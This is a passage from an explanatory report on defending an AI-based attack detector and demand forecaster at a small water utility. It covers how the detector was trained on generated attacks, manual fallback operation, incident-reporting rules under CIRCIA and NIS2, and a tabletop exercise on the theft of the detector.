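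The finished detector caught 89 of 103 successful test attacks on the chemical plant and 38 of 44 on the robotic arm, about 86 per cent in each case. Compared with the best existing method tested, it had a third of the false-positive rate on the chemical plant and detected nearly three times as many attacks on the robotic arm. However, the same search program generated both the training and test attacks, so a saboteur using other methods might evade the detector more often.

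Repeated retraining created new problems. A network trained only on new examples tends to forget old ones, so Hu and colleagues kept a sample of earlier records and retrained on those too. Performance also deteriorated late in long training, and they had to reset inactive parts of the network so it could keep learning.

Running the attacks is the larger obstacle. Each run on the chemical plant lasted between 5 and 12 simulated hours, so the 336 runs represent 70 to 168 days of operation, and 308 of them ended in a shutdown. No utility could do that to a working plant, so it would need a good simulator. The simulator and the recorded attacks would be worth more to a saboteur than the detector. The study also did not test an attacker who had stolen an earlier version of the detector, so it doesn't show that an evolving detector makes a stolen version less useful.

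### Running without the model, or by hand

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which they return to non-AI systems, and to include steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system in their incident plans. Tarnwick can easily fall back from its detector because the PLC already runs the pumps by fixed logic, and simple alarms for high and low levels can stay in place. Operators can use last week's demand in place of the forecaster's output.

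Running the station by hand is a much bigger step, which the utility should take only if it can't trust the PLC. If the pumps deliver 60 cubic metres an hour, somebody would have to attend them for about 17 hours to supply the 1,000 cubic metres the town needs over 48 hours.

Few operators are sure they could do this. In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, raised the problem in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report to US policymakers. According to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, the coalition cites a SANS survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

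The 15 per cent figure comes from the ninth annual SANS survey, presented on 10 November (SANS, 2026). SANS surveyed 696 industrial security practitioners and, according to Zorz, asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without centralised control, for more than 48 hours. While 15 per cent said they could, 34 per cent said they were partially capable and 40 per cent did not know. The 15 per cent figure measures confidence. It doesn't show that those respondents have tried it or that the other 85 per cent would fail. Hinton notes that seven security vendors sponsored the survey.

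An undated SANS page gives a more reassuring figure for water facilities, 61 per cent of which have tested and confirmed manual operation. It does not give a duration, and running a pump by hand for an afternoon is far easier than for two days. Staff can also lose the skill of manual operation, which CISA and ASD's ACSC list among the risks of relying on AI.

Through its CI Fortify initiative, CISA asks operators to prepare for isolation, which according to TechInformed means working without vendors or reliable internet access. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) adds that recovery plans should include practising the change to manual systems. Isolation would leave Tarnwick's on-site detector working but cut off the cloud forecaster.

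### Whether theft alone must be reported

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require covered operators to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties were not yet in force on 10 November 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule had been under White House review since 1 October, and that only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA. Others can report voluntarily, and CISA can use their reports to warn the vendor's other customers.

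The 2024 proposal suggests how the rule might treat a theft that disrupts nothing. As Alston & Bird summarise it, a reportable incident is one that leads to any of these outcomes:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the operator's systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its business or services
- unauthorised access to its systems, or to non-public information in them, through a compromised supplier or hosting provider.

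Disruption is therefore not essential. According to JD Supra, CISA also counts industrial control systems as information systems. But even a supplier's breach must have a significant impact to qualify (Covington, 2024). A detector in the vendor's repository also may not count as information in the utility's own systems. The loss of Tarnwick's small autoencoder alone would probably not qualify, but the theft of the assistant's logic diagrams and safety limits might. The final rule could set different criteria.

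The 72 hours would start when the operator reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. Cleary Gottlieb (2024) notes a duty to preserve related records. Other regulators may want reports too. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) warns that one incident at a utility can require several federal reports with different deadlines and definitions.

The EU's NIS2 directive already applies through national laws. Article 23 requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The directive's definition of an incident includes a loss of confidentiality. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to others. Theft without disruption can therefore trigger the duty to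 report if what the thief took could help cause serious harm.

### A tabletop exercise at Tarnwick

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident without touching the equipment. SANS, which sells training, recommends that engineers lead one every quarter. Operators should take part, since they would have to run the pumps in a real incident. But Zorz reports that only 58 per cent of these exercises require plant managers and frontline staff to attend, while 83 per cent require office IT security staff.

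The exercise begins at 9 a.m. on a Monday, when the vendor phones Maren Holt, the control engineer, to say that somebody downloaded the detector's complete folder sixteen days ago, including its scaling file and threshold. That afternoon, the vendor adds that the folder contained the integrator's password for remote access to the station. A week later, the vendor offers a free replacement, retrained on the original data.

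| When | Decision | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Keep the vendor's and integrator's connections open? | Save the connection logs, then close both; close them at once if anyone is connected unexpectedly |
| First hour | Switch off the detector? | No; warn operators not to rely on its silence |
| First hour | Who can check the tank? | Send someone to read the level on site and compare it with the screen |
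| First day | Did anyone use the password or alter anything? | Search 16 days of remote-access logs; compare the detector and PLC program with offline copies |
| First day | Run the station by hand? | Only if the PLC program has changed or the site reading contradicts the screen |
| First day | Report the theft? | In the US, voluntarily for now; in the EU, send an early warning within 24 hours if the incident could be significant |
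| First month | Accept the retrained detector? | Not as the whole remedy; compare its missed faults with those of the stolen version |
| First month | What to buy or change? | New passwords immediately, then an independent level gauge; a second detector only if tests show it catches different faults |
| First month | Reopen the vendor's connection? | Only for supervised sessions, after the vendor explains the breach and lists every remaining copy |

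The group should then repeat the first hour as if Holt were on holiday and her deputy, Tomas Reyes, were off sick. In the SANS survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.
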